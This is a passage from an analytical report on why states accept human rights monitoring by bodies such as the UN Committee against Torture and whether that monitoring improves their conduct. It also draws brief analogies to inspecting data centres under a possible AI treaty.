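Simmons and Danner's 2010 explanation of why states join the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities, is closer to lock-in. As Hollyer and Rosendorff summarise it, a government joins to make a believable promise that it will not attack opposition groups. Hollyer and Rosendorff object that such a bargain needs promises from both sides, because a government that commits itself alone may embolden its opponents. Hill cites a study by Chapman and Chaudoin, which found that states joining the court had less internal violence beforehand than states that stayed out. One would expect the reverse if the court mainly attracted governments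 trying to end violent conflicts, though some may still have joined for that reason.

### Regional courts compared with a treaty

Hill compared strong and weak monitoring of almost the same rights. He studied when 41 states accepted the European Court of Human Rights, from 1950 to 1998, and when 29 states accepted the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, from 1969 to 2004. He also studied when countries in the same two regions ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights, whose committee cannot issue binding judgments. If governments join to restrain themselves or their successors, weak and new democracies should favour the courts but show no special interest in the covenant.

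The Americas fit this prediction well. The likelihood of accepting the court rose with democracy, then dropped quickly among the most democratic states. The United States, Canada and Jamaica ratified the covenant but did not accept the court. New democracies often moved fast. Uruguay accepted the court about seven weeks after an elected president took office in 1985, and Chile did so within five months of its first elected government after Pinochet. No clearly autocratic government accepted the court, although El Salvador ratified the covenant in 1979 under a mostly military junta.

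Autocracies stayed out of the European Court too, while Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union ratified the covenant under communist rule. The rest of the European evidence is less clear. The strongest democracies were only slightly less likely to accept the court, since Britain and several others did. A recent increase in democracy had no clear effect either. From 1994 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, was moving to make the court's jurisdiction compulsory, so former communist countries that accepted it around then may have been responding to pressure.

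Hill's measure is easier to interpret than the ten-item score, which he criticises for treating even NATO as a human rights organisation. He acknowledges a contrary result in later work by Cole, who found no correlation between democratisation and joining the optional protocols that give UN committees more authority. The results may differ because a committee's opinion on a complaint is much weaker than a court's judgment.

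### A simple joining condition

Most of these explanations fit one rule. A government joins a monitoring body if

B > S + D

where B is the total benefit it expects from membership, S is the sovereignty cost and D is the disclosure cost. B includes whatever the government expects from lock-in, signalling, rewards, grateful groups at home and keeping up with its neighbours. S is the cost the government actually expects to bear, so it can be small even if the written rules are strict, as long as enforcement is unlikely.

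The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. They compare a human rights court that issues binding judgments with a committee that can only comment on governments' reports.

| | New democracy | Stable democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court: benefit (B) | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Court: sovereignty cost (S) | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Court: disclosure cost (D) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Court: net result** | **+6** | **−2** | **−10** |
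| Committee: benefit (B) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Committee: sovereignty cost (S) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Committee: disclosure cost (D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Committee: net result** | **+3** | **+1** | **+1** |

Suppose the new democracy's benefit of 12 from the court consists of 7 for lock-in, 3 for signalling and 2 for aid. The stable democracy gets 1 for lock-in and 3 from satisfying its campaigners. The autocracy gets 4 in aid, but its sovereignty cost is much higher because it rules by methods the court would forbid. Only the new democracy joins the court, while all three governments join the committee. The stable democracy would join the court if its benefit rose by slightly more than 2 points, but the autocracy would need a rise of more than 10.

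Costs and benefits are linked. When the new democracy joins the committee instead of the court, its sovereignty cost falls from 5 to 1, but its benefit also falls, from 12 to 4, because a body that can't restrain anyone offers little lock-in and a poor signal. Negotiators who weaken a body to attract more members may therefore make it less useful to the governments that wanted it most. Lowering the disclosure cost doesn't weaken lock-in in the same way, because a rival's knowledge of a country's secrets does nothing to restrain that country's next government. If the court's staff could learn military secrets, the new democracy would refuse to join once the disclosure cost, D, reached 7.

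Researchers can see whether a government joined, but not the separate parts of B. The new democracy would make the same choice if lock-in were worth 2 and aid were worth 7. Hafner-Burton and colleagues admit that they cannot directly observe lock-in, signalling or inducements, and they expect any of the three to lead democratising states to join demanding institutions. Timing doesn't distinguish these motives either. Argentina accepted the Inter-American Court in September 1984, about nine months after military rule ended. A government might have done this because it feared another coup, or because it wanted to reassure its own citizens or impress foreign lenders.

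Ministers are more likely to admit their real reasons in confidence, so private records could help show why governments join. Moravcsik had confidential records only from the British government, which opposed the compulsory court. For the court's supporters, he relied on public arguments like Teitgen's. These suggest lock-in, but politicians also choose public arguments for their effect on an audience.

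The evidence reveals even less about the disclosure cost, because D is close to zero for most human rights bodies.

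## How human rights treaty bodies monitor states, and which powers states accept

A government can join a human rights treaty and still refuse some of the powers of the body that monitors it. The UN Convention against Torture, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984, has 176 members, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*. All of them must report to the Committee against Torture, a body of independent experts. Each government decides separately whether the committee may open inquiries into its conduct, whether the committee may hear complaints, and whether another group of experts may enter its prisons.

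### One round of reporting

The committee normally starts with a government's own report. A government must submit its first report within a year of joining the treaty and another every four years, according to the Convention against Torture Initiative, a group of governments that promotes the treaty. The committee also sends each government a written list of questions. If it sends the list before the government writes its report, the answers serve as the report.

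In August 2025, Albania's third periodic report was awaiting review, according to a list the UN Committee against Torture (2025) published before its November session. OMCT, the World Organisation Against Torture, reports that representatives of 40 civil society organisations privately briefed the committee during that session on Albania and the three other countries under review. These briefings matter because they give the committee evidence that the government has not chosen. They can also endanger the people who give them, so one committee member follows up allegations of reprisals.

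The public dialogue with Albania took place on 19 and 20 November. OMCT's *Albania* (2025) names Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov and Naoko Maeda as the committee's rapporteurs for the country. Albania's ambassador to the UN in Geneva led the delegation. The committee was concerned that people awaiting trial reportedly made up about 57 per cent of all detainees, and it raised the treatment of migrants and asylum seekers. Its members could compare the delegation's answers with what campaigners had told them, but they couldn't visit an Albanian jail to check either account.

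At the end of the session, the committee published concluding observations on each country, setting out its concerns and recommendations. It also picked out some issues on which the government must report back before the next full review. For Azerbaijan, these included the independence of lawyers and the protection of human rights defenders. Azerbaijan was one of eleven states whose follow-up reports had reached the committee by November 2025, according to UN Geneva (2025), the UN's information service in Geneva. In December, OMCT and a network of lawyers published their own account of what Azerbaijan had done, the *Follow-up report to the Concluding Observations of the Committee against Torture* (2025).

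The sovereignty cost of this procedure is low. A government has to explain itself in public every few years and may face embarrassing questions, but keeps control of its territory and can ignore the advice. The disclosure cost is even lower, because the government decides what goes into its report.

### Inquiries, complaints and visits

Article 20 of the Convention against Torture allows the Committee against Torture to act between states' periodic reports. If the committee receives reliable information containing well-founded indications that a state systematically practises torture, it invites the government to respond. It may then appoint one or more of its members to make a confidential inquiry. They can visit the country only if the government agrees. The committee sends the government its findings and any suggestions. After consulting the government, it may publish a summary in its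 annual report.

A state can refuse this procedure under Article 28, but only when it signs or joins the treaty; otherwise it has consented. It can withdraw its refusal later, and at least thirteen states have. Most were communist or formerly communist states, beginning with Hungary in 1989. But five of the fourteen states that have joined since the start of 2018 refused inquiries, most recently Saint Lucia in February 2026.

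By contrast, the committee can consider complaints against a state only if that state has declared that it accepts them. Declarations under Article 21 cover claims by other members that the state is breaking the treaty, and those under Article 22 cover complaints from individuals who say they are victims. Governments often limit these declarations. The United States and Britain accept complaints only from states that have made the same declaration, and Chile's declaration covers only acts that began after Chile made it.

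For visits, a state has to join a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture. Its members agree in advance to admit the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a group of 25 experts, to places where people are held against their will. Unlike the committee's investigators, the subcommittee doesn't need a new invitation for each visit. The protocol forbids reservations, but Article 24 lets a new member postpone some of its obligations. The Philippines joined in 2012 and postponed the subcommittee's visits, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture*.

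After a visit, the subcommittee sends the government a report, which becomes public only if the government requests it. By the end of 2025, the subcommittee had sent 95 reports and governments had released 58 of them, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). A government can therefore accept the system's most intrusive form of monitoring and still keep the results private.

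### Do states refuse the more intrusive powers?

The table shows how many of the convention's 176 members accept each power. The figures for inquiries and complaints come from a count of the declarations in the UN Treaty Collection in May 2026. The figure for visits comes from *Base de datos OPCAT*, a database of the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT).

| Power | How a state consents | States accepting | Share of members |
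|---|---|---|---|
| Review of reports | By joining the convention | 176 | 100% |
| Confidential inquiries (Article 20) | By joining, unless it opts out | 157 | 89% |
| Complaints from other states (Article 21) | By a separate declaration | 63 | 36% |
| Complaints from individuals (Article 22) | By a separate declaration | 70 | 40% |
| Visits to places of detention | By joining the Optional Protocol | 96 | 55% |

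Some entries are debatable. The 19 states that refuse inquiries include Poland, which refused them when it signed the treaty under communist rule and whose refusal still appears in the record. The 157 that accept them include Cuba, which insists that the committee get its consent before even the first steps of an inquiry, and Indonesia, which demands strict respect for its sovereignty and territorial integrity.

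More states accept visits than accept either kind of complaint, even though visits are the most intrusive, so governments are not mainly avoiding intrusion. Part of the pattern comes from the default rules. The committee can investigate systematic torture unless a state opts out, but it can consider individual complaints only if the state makes a declaration accepting them. Eighty-eight states allow the investigations but not the complaints. Some of these governments may have chosen this deliberately, but many probably never got round to making a declaration.

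More states accept visits than complaints. One likely reason is that an individual complaint can end with a public finding that the government mistreated a particular person, whereas a visit ends with confidential advice. The figures are consistent with governments minding a public judgment more than a foreign visit, though it may also matter that visits are rare and that members of the protocol can apply for grants from a special fund. Inaction can't explain the difference, because a government has to act to accept either, and joining another treaty usually takes more work than making a declaration.

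China refuses inquiries, has accepted neither kind of complaint and has not joined the protocol. The United States accepts inquiries and complaints from other states, but not complaints from individuals or visits under the protocol. Britain, Japan and Uganda are the only other states that accept complaints from states but not from individuals. Russia accepts inquiries and both kinds of complaint because the Soviet government agreed to them on 1 October 1991, less than three months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and no later government has reversed that decision. Formal acceptance is therefore a poor guide to how much scrutiny a state's present government would choose.

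### Pakistan's reservations

A state can also use reservations to weaken the rules that the committee monitors. When Pakistan ratified the convention in June 2010, it said that five articles would apply only where they did not conflict with its constitution and Sharia law. These articles require members to make torture a crime, detain suspects, investigate allegations, hear complaints and prevent lesser forms of ill-treatment. A sixth article bans sending people to countries where they would face torture, and Pakistan made it subject to its laws on extradition and foreigners.

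Many governments objected that these reservations defeated the treaty's purpose, which would make the reservations invalid. Canada complained that other members could not tell how far Pakistan had accepted the treaty. The United States pointed out that Pakistan had also opted out of inquiries, so the committee could not investigate if signs of systematic torture emerged.

The objecting states disagreed about the legal effect of their objections. The Czech Republic declared that the whole convention applied between it and Pakistan, without the reservations. The United States said that the six articles applied except where Pakistan's reservations limited them. No court was likely to settle the disagreement, because Pakistan had also refused the article that lets one member take another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice.

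The United States was open to a similar criticism. When it ratified in 1994, it accepted the ban on lesser ill-treatment only as far as its constitution already prohibited such treatment, and Finland objected. Pakistan has since dropped its reservations to the six articles, perhaps partly because of the protests, but it still refuses inquiries. It does have to defend its reports to the committee, which reviewed it again in April 2026.

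### Why the inspectors left Australia

Australia joined the Optional Protocol in 2017, and the subcommittee planned its first visit for 16 to 27 October 2022. It suspended the visit on 23 October, saying that it had been unable to enter several places of detention, had struggled to carry out full visits at others and had not received all the documents it had requested (*UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation*, Scoop, 2022).

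Inspectors could not get full access to prisons and mental health facilities in New South Wales and Queensland, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia’s credibility on human rights at risk as UN terminates visit*. The subcommittee asked for assurances that it could work without restriction, and when Australia did not provide them within a reasonable time, the subcommittee terminated the visit in February 2023. Its chair praised the cooperation of the federal authorities but said that access in two states remained unresolved, as reported in Dawn's *UN panel terminates visit to Australia* (2023).

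Under treaty law, a state cannot use its domestic arrangements to excuse a breach, so Australia had failed to keep its promise even though its national government had cooperated. But the subcommittee could do little except leave and explain why. Australia had consented to the visits without making sure that the authorities who controlled the buildings would let inspectors in. A government that joined an AI inspection treaty could face the same problem with the companies that own its data centres.

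Australia's own inspectors note that the subcommittee has terminated only one other visit, to Rwanda (ACT Inspector of Custodial Services, *NPM Joint statement*, 2024). The subcommittee suspended that visit in October 2017. It complained about limits on access to some places of detention and on the confidentiality of interviews, and it feared reprisals against people it had interviewed. Access to every building would not have been enough in Rwanda, because prisoners also had to be able to talk to the inspectors safely.

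Outright failures of this kind are rare. By early 2023 the subcommittee had made over 80 visits to more than 60 countries. Most governments that promise access apparently do let the inspectors in, although the number of visits doesn't show how much the inspectors could see.

### Late reports and missing money

Many governments avoid scrutiny by not sending their reports. In its 2024 annual report, the UN Committee against Torture counted 28 states whose first report was overdue and 49 whose later reports were overdue. Together they made up over two-fifths of the parties to the Convention against Torture. In 2021 the figures were 28 and 40. Vanuatu's first report, due in 2012, was still missing in August 2025, as was South Sudan's, due in 2016.

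The committee's rules allow it to review a state that hasn't submitted a report, using whatever information it has, including material from outside the UN. This removes some of the advantage of not reporting, since the government loses the chance to present its own version first.

But the committee could not keep up if every government reported on time. With 176 members and a report due every four years, it would have to complete 44 reviews a year. It held only two sessions in the year to 1 May 2026 because it was short of cash, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session after Adopting Concluding Observations* (2026). It reviewed four countries at each session. At that pace, a member could expect a review about once every 22 years. Late reporting keeps the queue short, which hides some of this shortfall.

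The UN is short of cash because some of its members pay their contributions late or not at all. In 2025 the Committee against Torture lost its July session and one week of its November session, and it postponed six country reviews and 30 individual complaints, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Opens Eighty-Fourth Session in Geneva* (2026). Inquiries are in an even weaker position because the formula the UN uses to fund treaty bodies leaves them out, according to *At a crossroads* (2026), a submission involving the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a campaign group.

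Visits are badly affected because they cannot be done by video call. The subcommittee planned eight for 2025 and made four, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique. Its members spoke to more than 900 people and went to over 100 places of detention on those visits. Planned visits to Burundi, Mexico, France and Afghanistan did not take place that year, though the subcommittee later saved enough to pay for the Mexico visit in 2026. At four visits a year, each of the 96 member states would wait 24 years on average between visits.

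Governments have also been slow to nominate candidates for the subcommittee. By mid-July, they had put forward only six for the 13 seats up for election in October 2026, according to *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections* by GQUAL, a campaign for equal representation of women in international bodies.

In 1987, East Germany openly tried to use money to limit the committee. The convention's members shared the committee's expenses at that time, and East Germany, which had opted out of inquiries, declared that it would pay only for the activities it had accepted. Sixteen governments objected. The Dutch government argued that the other members would have to make up the difference. East Germany withdrew the declaration in September 1990, a few weeks before German reunification.

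A general shortage of money can have a similar effect without any government having to defend a refusal. If inspectors are unlikely to come, a state gives up less by joining, but membership is also less useful for lock-in and signalling.

### Inspectors from the same country

The Optional Protocol partly makes up for the rarity of international visits by requiring each member to have a national preventive mechanism, an independent domestic body that visits places of detention. This body may be a new institution, an ombudsman or an existing human rights commission. *Factsheet SPT*, by FIACAT, a Christian network that campaigns against torture, says a state must set one up within a year of joining, or within four years if it has postponed the obligation.

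Domestic inspectors can return to the same prison much more often than a UN team. The subcommittee's chair, María Luisa Romero, pointed out in an announcement reported by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB that they keep visiting even when the subcommittee cannot. The arrangement also reduces the sovereignty cost, because domestic inspectors make most of the visits. The international mandate gives them some protection, because a government that abolished its mechanism without replacing it would break a treaty.

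Many governments have been slow to meet this obligation too. APT counts 79 mechanisms among the 96 members. Five of the mechanisms date from 2025, including those of Australia and Benin. Benin joined the protocol in 2006, so its mechanism was in place only about eighteen years after the usual deadline.

A mechanism can also have too little authority or money to do its work. In February 2023, several Australian inspectorates in a national network called on all the country's governments to appoint inspectors where they had not yet done so, write the inspectors' powers into law and fund them fully (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *NPM Network Joint Statement*, 2023). The subcommittee has found that national human rights institutions with many other duties often struggle to fit inspections in. It asks the mechanisms to assess themselves and uses their answers when it visits, which provides some outside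 check on inspectors funded by their own government.

A similar arrangement for AI would keep foreign inspectors out of data centres, so states would reveal less to foreigners. But while prison inspectors mainly have to protect prisoners, AI inspectors would also have to convince a rival government that the state was complying, and that government would have little reason to trust inspectors appointed by the state it suspects of cheating.

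## Whether human rights monitoring changes what governments do

A government can submit its reports on time and answer the monitoring committee's questions while continuing to torture people. To find out whether monitoring changes anything, researchers have to estimate how the same government would have behaved without it, which nobody can observe. So they compare a treaty's members with non-members, or a country's record before and after it joined. Both comparisons can mislead, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how badly.

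### Ratification without improvement

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) used data from 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than countries that hadn't, but democratic and wealthy countries tend to have better records anyway. Hathaway therefore estimated the record each country would be expected to have, given its wealth, level of democracy, population, wars and record in the previous year, and compared ratifying countries' actual records with those estimates.

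For most of the UN treaties, Hathaway found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members. The two exceptions were the Genocide Convention, where membership was associated with worse genocide ratings, and the Convention against Torture, where it was associated with more torture. Some regional treaties showed similar results. Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices across all its members.

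The two results linking ratification of UN treaties to worse practices depend on the choice of model. The result for genocide appeared only when the model allowed for fixed differences between countries, and the one for torture appeared only when it did not. The findings of no effect were more stable. The study is therefore better evidence that ratification did little good than that it did harm.

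Hathaway offered an explanation for how ratification could do harm. A government that ratifies a treaty takes on a duty and also announces a position. If other governments reward the announcement and rarely check what happens next, ratifying can relieve the pressure for real reform. She acknowledged that worse governments might instead be more likely to ratify, and that she had found no statistical way to rule this out.

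Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that joined the Genocide Convention had better genocide ratings than expected, and those that accepted the complaints protocol of the covenant on civil and political rights had better civil liberties. But full democracies that joined the Convention against Torture had worse torture ratings than expected. Most of the good results also disappeared when Hathaway included less complete democracies.

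Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They rated each government's repression from 1 (systematic) to 5 (rare), combining murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment in one score. They relied mainly on the US State Department's annual human rights reports and secondarily on Amnesty International's. They also counted how many of six main UN treaties each state had ratified, and controlled for its wealth, trade, population, level of democracy and past repression.

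States that had ratified more of the six treaties tended to be more repressive (coefficient −0.069 per treaty, standard error 0.02). In the model, an autocracy with average links to international campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations had a 28 per cent chance of widespread repression if it had ratified none of the treaties and a 42 per cent chance if it had ratified all six. For a democracy, the chance rose from 18 to 30 per cent.

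Membership of international non-governmental organisations, unlike treaty ratification, was associated with less repression. An autocracy that had ratified no treaties had a 32 per cent chance of widespread repression if its citizens belonged to no such organisations, and 24 per cent if they belonged to many. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this combination a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify for show, and campaigners then use the promise against them. But a government that is already becoming less repressive may let its citizens join more international organisations, so the memberships could be partly a result of the improvement.

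The finding about treaties has a different weakness. The average state ratified more treaties over these years, and reported repression also rose, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for differences between years, the coefficient halved to −0.034 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. That version also left out past repression, which may explain part of the change. They stress that the estimate remained negative, but it gives little reason to think ratifying a treaty makes a government more violent.

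### When compliant states join

Because of selection effects, researchers can credit a treaty with good behaviour that its members would have shown anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this problem central to the study of treaties in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that states may keep most of their treaty commitments because most treaties require little of them. Other scholars had concluded from the same high compliance that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A ban on submarines, for example, would have no depth for a landlocked country with no navy, because that country would comply anyway.

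An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of 100 states have 10 cases of torture a year each, and the other half have 50 each. A treaty against torture opens for signature and has no effect on how much any state tortures. Most of the states with little torture join, and most of the others do not.

| | States that join | States that stay out | Cases per state, before and after |
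|---|---|---|---|
| Little torture | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Much torture | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Average cases per state** | **18** | **42** | |

Members average (40 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 50 = 18 cases, and non-members average 42. The treaty appears to have cut torture by more than half, although it prevented none. Comparing governments within each row would reveal the mistake, because members and non-members in the same row have identical records. But researchers do not know which row a government belongs in, since that depends partly on its intentions.

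Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose 40 of the states with much torture join, along with only 10 of the others, and the treaty reduces torture by a fifth in every member. Members now average (10 × 8 + 40 × 40) / 50 = 33.6 cases and non-members average 18, so a useful treaty looks harmful. This could have happened with the Convention against Torture, which many governments that practised torture joined. Selection also seems to depend on how demanding a treaty is. *International Regimes for Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2012) reports that a 2005 study by Cole found that states' human rights records did not predict whether they ratified a treaty, except when it created extra monitoring procedures. Repressive governments tended to avoid those treaties, so studies of strict monitoring are especially likely to overstate its benefits.

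The best-known attempt to measure selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. In 2000, Simmons reported that governments that had accepted this duty were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she controlled for the obvious economic reasons for doing so. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein modelled the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, and most of the apparent effect disappeared. She argued that the Fund encouraged governments to sign once they were ready to comply, so signing mainly identified the governments that would have complied anyway.

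Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They matched each signatory with a similar government that had not signed, and still found that signing reduced restrictions. Matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured, so it does not fully answer von Stein, who was concerned about unmeasured ones. But her model needed strong assumptions about those unmeasured differences. Governments would also have had little reason to wait until they were ready if signing did not constrain them at all, which favours Simmons and Hopkins.

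In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu estimated governments' preferences, which earlier researchers could not measure. He inferred them from the many treaties each government had or hadn't joined, much as political scientists infer a legislator's views from votes. He then compared members of a human rights treaty with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. In this comparison, the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, while the Convention against Torture and the covenant on civil and political rights had no clear effect on the abuses they prohibit. However, a government's willingness to sign treaties, which its treaty record reflects, may differ from its willingness to comply with them.

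*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* makes a related criticism of research on the torture convention. Scholars usually explain ratification in one model and compliance in another, but a government deciding whether to join will consider if it intends to comply. Effective courts can deter governments that torture from joining, so courts may improve the record of a treaty's members partly by keeping such governments out.

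### Stricter reports and better behaviour

All these studies need a measure of abuse, and most take it from annual reports by Amnesty International and the State Department. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that the people writing these reports came to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. If he is right, researchers who treat a score from 1980 as equivalent to the same score from 2000 would miss real improvements.

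Some of his evidence doesn't depend on statistics. In the 1960s and 1970s, Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners. Guatemalan state agents often made opponents disappear during this period, but Amnesty did not document the practice until 1976. Courts also changed their standards. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously classified as inhuman and degrading treatment, a less serious category.

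To correct for this, Fariss uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. He treats a country's actual respect for human rights in a given year as a hidden quantity, θ. Simplified, and leaving out random error, a source puts the country above a certain category on its scale if

βθ > α

where β is how closely the source follows θ, and α is the standard for that category. Earlier models kept α the same in every year. Fariss lets α change for scores based on annual reports but keeps it fixed for records of events such as genocides and mass killings, which researchers update as they learn more about the past. If the report-based scores worsen over time relative to the event records, the model infers that the reports became stricter.

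Suppose β is 1 and a country's θ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 between two years, while the standard for "torture is rare" rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The country meets the standard in the first year and fails it in the second, although its behaviour has improved. After correcting for the changing standard, Fariss found that respect for human rights had improved worldwide and that ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better practices. *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (Fariss 2017) extended the result to other UN human rights treaties.

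Word counts published by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui give Fariss some unintended support. They had worried that reports might cover a country more closely after it ratified a treaty, so they examined what the State Department wrote about torture in 14 countries that had joined the Convention against Torture. They saw no systematic increase, but the average length rose from 256 words three years before ratification to 551 words about three years after, and the text was longer for 11 of the 14 countries. This doesn't show that ratification caused the increase, since the reports may have been getting longer for every country, which is what Fariss's argument implies. If the standard rose for all countries at once, allowing for differences between years would also remove much of the resulting bias, which may help explain why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's coefficient halved when they did so.

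In 2018 David Cingranelli, who helped create one of the standard sets of human rights scores, and Mikhail Filippov objected that Fariss's worldwide trend depends too heavily on mass killings. They replaced the data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, and the model produced the same improvement. When they gave all the sources similar influence, the improvement disappeared. This is a serious objection for anyone interested in torture, because a government can stop massacring villagers while its police go on beating suspects. It makes the size of the correction very uncertain, though it does not refute the evidence from Amnesty's history and the European court that standards rose.

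Even if Fariss's scores are right, the selection problem remains, because governments that were already improving may have been more likely to ratify. His work removes much of the reason to believe that treaties make governments worse, but it does not prove that they help.

### What repeated reviews add

Most of these studies test whether membership changes behaviour, but members of the same treaty can receive very different amounts of monitoring. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, therefore compared parties to the Convention against Torture with one another. Their data cover 154 parties from 1988 to 2014, of which 53 had completed at least three rounds of reporting and review. Because every state in the study had joined, they did not have to explain why some governments ratify and others do not, but they still had to account for some members reporting more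 than others.

*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) had found that a government was more likely to report if its neighbours did, if it was committed to human rights and if it had capable institutions. Commitment and capable institutions could also reduce torture directly. To account for this, Creamer and Simmons estimated each state's chance of undergoing a review in a given year from characteristics such as these and its wealth, level of democracy and past record. They then gave more weight to states whose history of reviews was unexpected. In the simplest version of this method, a reviewed state with a 20 per cent chance of review counts as 1/0.2 = 5 states, while one with an 80 per cent chance counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weights make reviewed and unreviewed states more alike in the characteristics the researchers measured.

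A single review raised a state's human rights score two years later by an estimated 0.150 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero and became indistinguishable in other versions of the model. The number of reviews mattered more, with each additional one raising the score by about 0.235. Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian officers from the leadership of the armed forces and police. Creamer and Simmons call the effect of reviews modest, but it seems fairly large for a review meeting in Geneva when compared with Argentina's gain.

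They also tested how wrong their assumptions would have to be to undermine the result. The effect would lose statistical significance at the 5 per cent level if factors missing from the model made reviewed states better than the others by 0.1, about two-fifths of the estimated effect. A government's willingness to reform is hard to measure and could plausibly produce a difference of this size.

The study also relies on Fariss's scores, so the dispute about them applies to its results too. The scores combine torture with killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, so we can't tell from a rise of 0.235 which of these became less common. Still, the study is better evidence for monitoring than any simple comparison of members and non-members. It also makes the committee's shortage of money look more serious, since a member that waits decades for its next review will hardly benefit from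 repeated reviews.

### Can't comply or won't comply

Downs and his colleagues were answering Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who thought that states seldom set out to break their treaties. A government may break one because a rule is ambiguous, because it lacks money or trained staff, or because changing the law takes years. On this view, a monitoring body should explain the rules, ask for information and help governments that are struggling. Downs and his colleagues thought this advice worked only for shallow treaties, because the more a treaty requires, the more a government gains by cheating and the more the other members need a way to punish it.

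The example of torture gives some support to both sides. Police officers and prison guards commit torture in thousands of separate places, and Creamer and Simmons point out that national leaders cannot control all of them. A minister who wants to stop torture might therefore fail. But leaders also find torture useful, especially when they face violent opposition, and they can use incapacity as an excuse.

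Chile's response to the Committee against Torture shows how a slow legislature and unwilling legislators can both limit compliance in the same country. In 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a law within months, but it never got out of the lower house. Ten deputies introduced another bill in 2014, and a new law passed in November 2016. The seven-year delay is consistent with a slow legislature. However, legislators also decided against changes they were able to make. Congress dropped an article from the new law that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and time limits for torture, and it debated Chile's amnesty laws without repealing them, although the committee had criticised them.

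Studies that compare many countries seldom show whether a government with a poor record after ratification couldn't improve or didn't try, because the data look the same either way. Incapacity alone doesn't easily explain Hathaway's result for full democracies that joined the torture convention, since such countries usually have working courts and ministries. *Justice Lost* examined whether human rights treaties could reform the most repressive governments, and its subtitle refers to their failure "where needed most". This suggests that intent matters, although some of the worst abusers are also weak states in civil wars.

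Other governments have little reason to punish either kind of failure. As Hathaway explains, a state that breaks a trade agreement harms its partners, who can retaliate in kind, but a state that tortures its own citizens does not directly threaten anyone abroad. No government would retaliate by torturing its own people. An AI agreement would be more like a trade agreement in this respect, because a rival would care a great deal about a forbidden training run.

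### Where monitoring appears to work

Foreign governments do so little to enforce human rights treaties that compliance depends largely on people inside the country. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that treaties help these people by putting an issue on the government's agenda, giving lawyers something to cite in court, and encouraging citizens to organise. She expected the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights that treaties protect, and citizens of a stable autocracy risk too much by demanding them.

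Her results for the Convention against Torture fit this prediction. Ratification was followed by improvement mainly in countries with some recent experience of democracy. To deal with selection, she first predicted which governments would ratify, partly from their legal traditions and their neighbours' behaviour. This works only if these factors affect torture solely through ratification. That is doubtful for neighbours' behaviour, since a wave of democratisation can lead countries across a region to ratify more treaties and torture less.

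Courts are best able to enforce human rights treaties when victims can prove their case. In *Best Evidence* (2013), Lupu argued that judges can protect free speech and religion fairly easily because a ban on a newspaper or a church leaves public evidence. Torture is harder to prove because it usually happens in secret and the officials who hold the evidence are often the suspects. He found that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights improved respect for freedoms such as speech and religion in countries with independent courts, but did not have the same effect on torture and killings. A monitoring body that collects evidence victims can't get might therefore make domestic courts more useful.

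Campaign groups also supply evidence. Creamer and Simmons counted the alternative reports that organisations sent to the Committee against Torture for 49 reviews between 2007 and 2014. The committee typically received more than five for each government report, and in all but two years most came from local rather than international organisations. The groups sent few reports where torture was rare and more where it was common. In its 2010 conclusions on Ecuador, the committee pointed out discrepancies in the government's account that a local foundation for victims of violence had already identified.

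Newspapers and legislators can use public findings. In the leading papers of 15 Latin American countries, coverage of the committee rose sharply in the year of a review and stayed above its earlier level a year later. Mexican and Venezuelan papers each published more than 30 articles in the year of a review. So the news reached people at home, but Creamer and Simmons did not test whether countries with more coverage improved faster.

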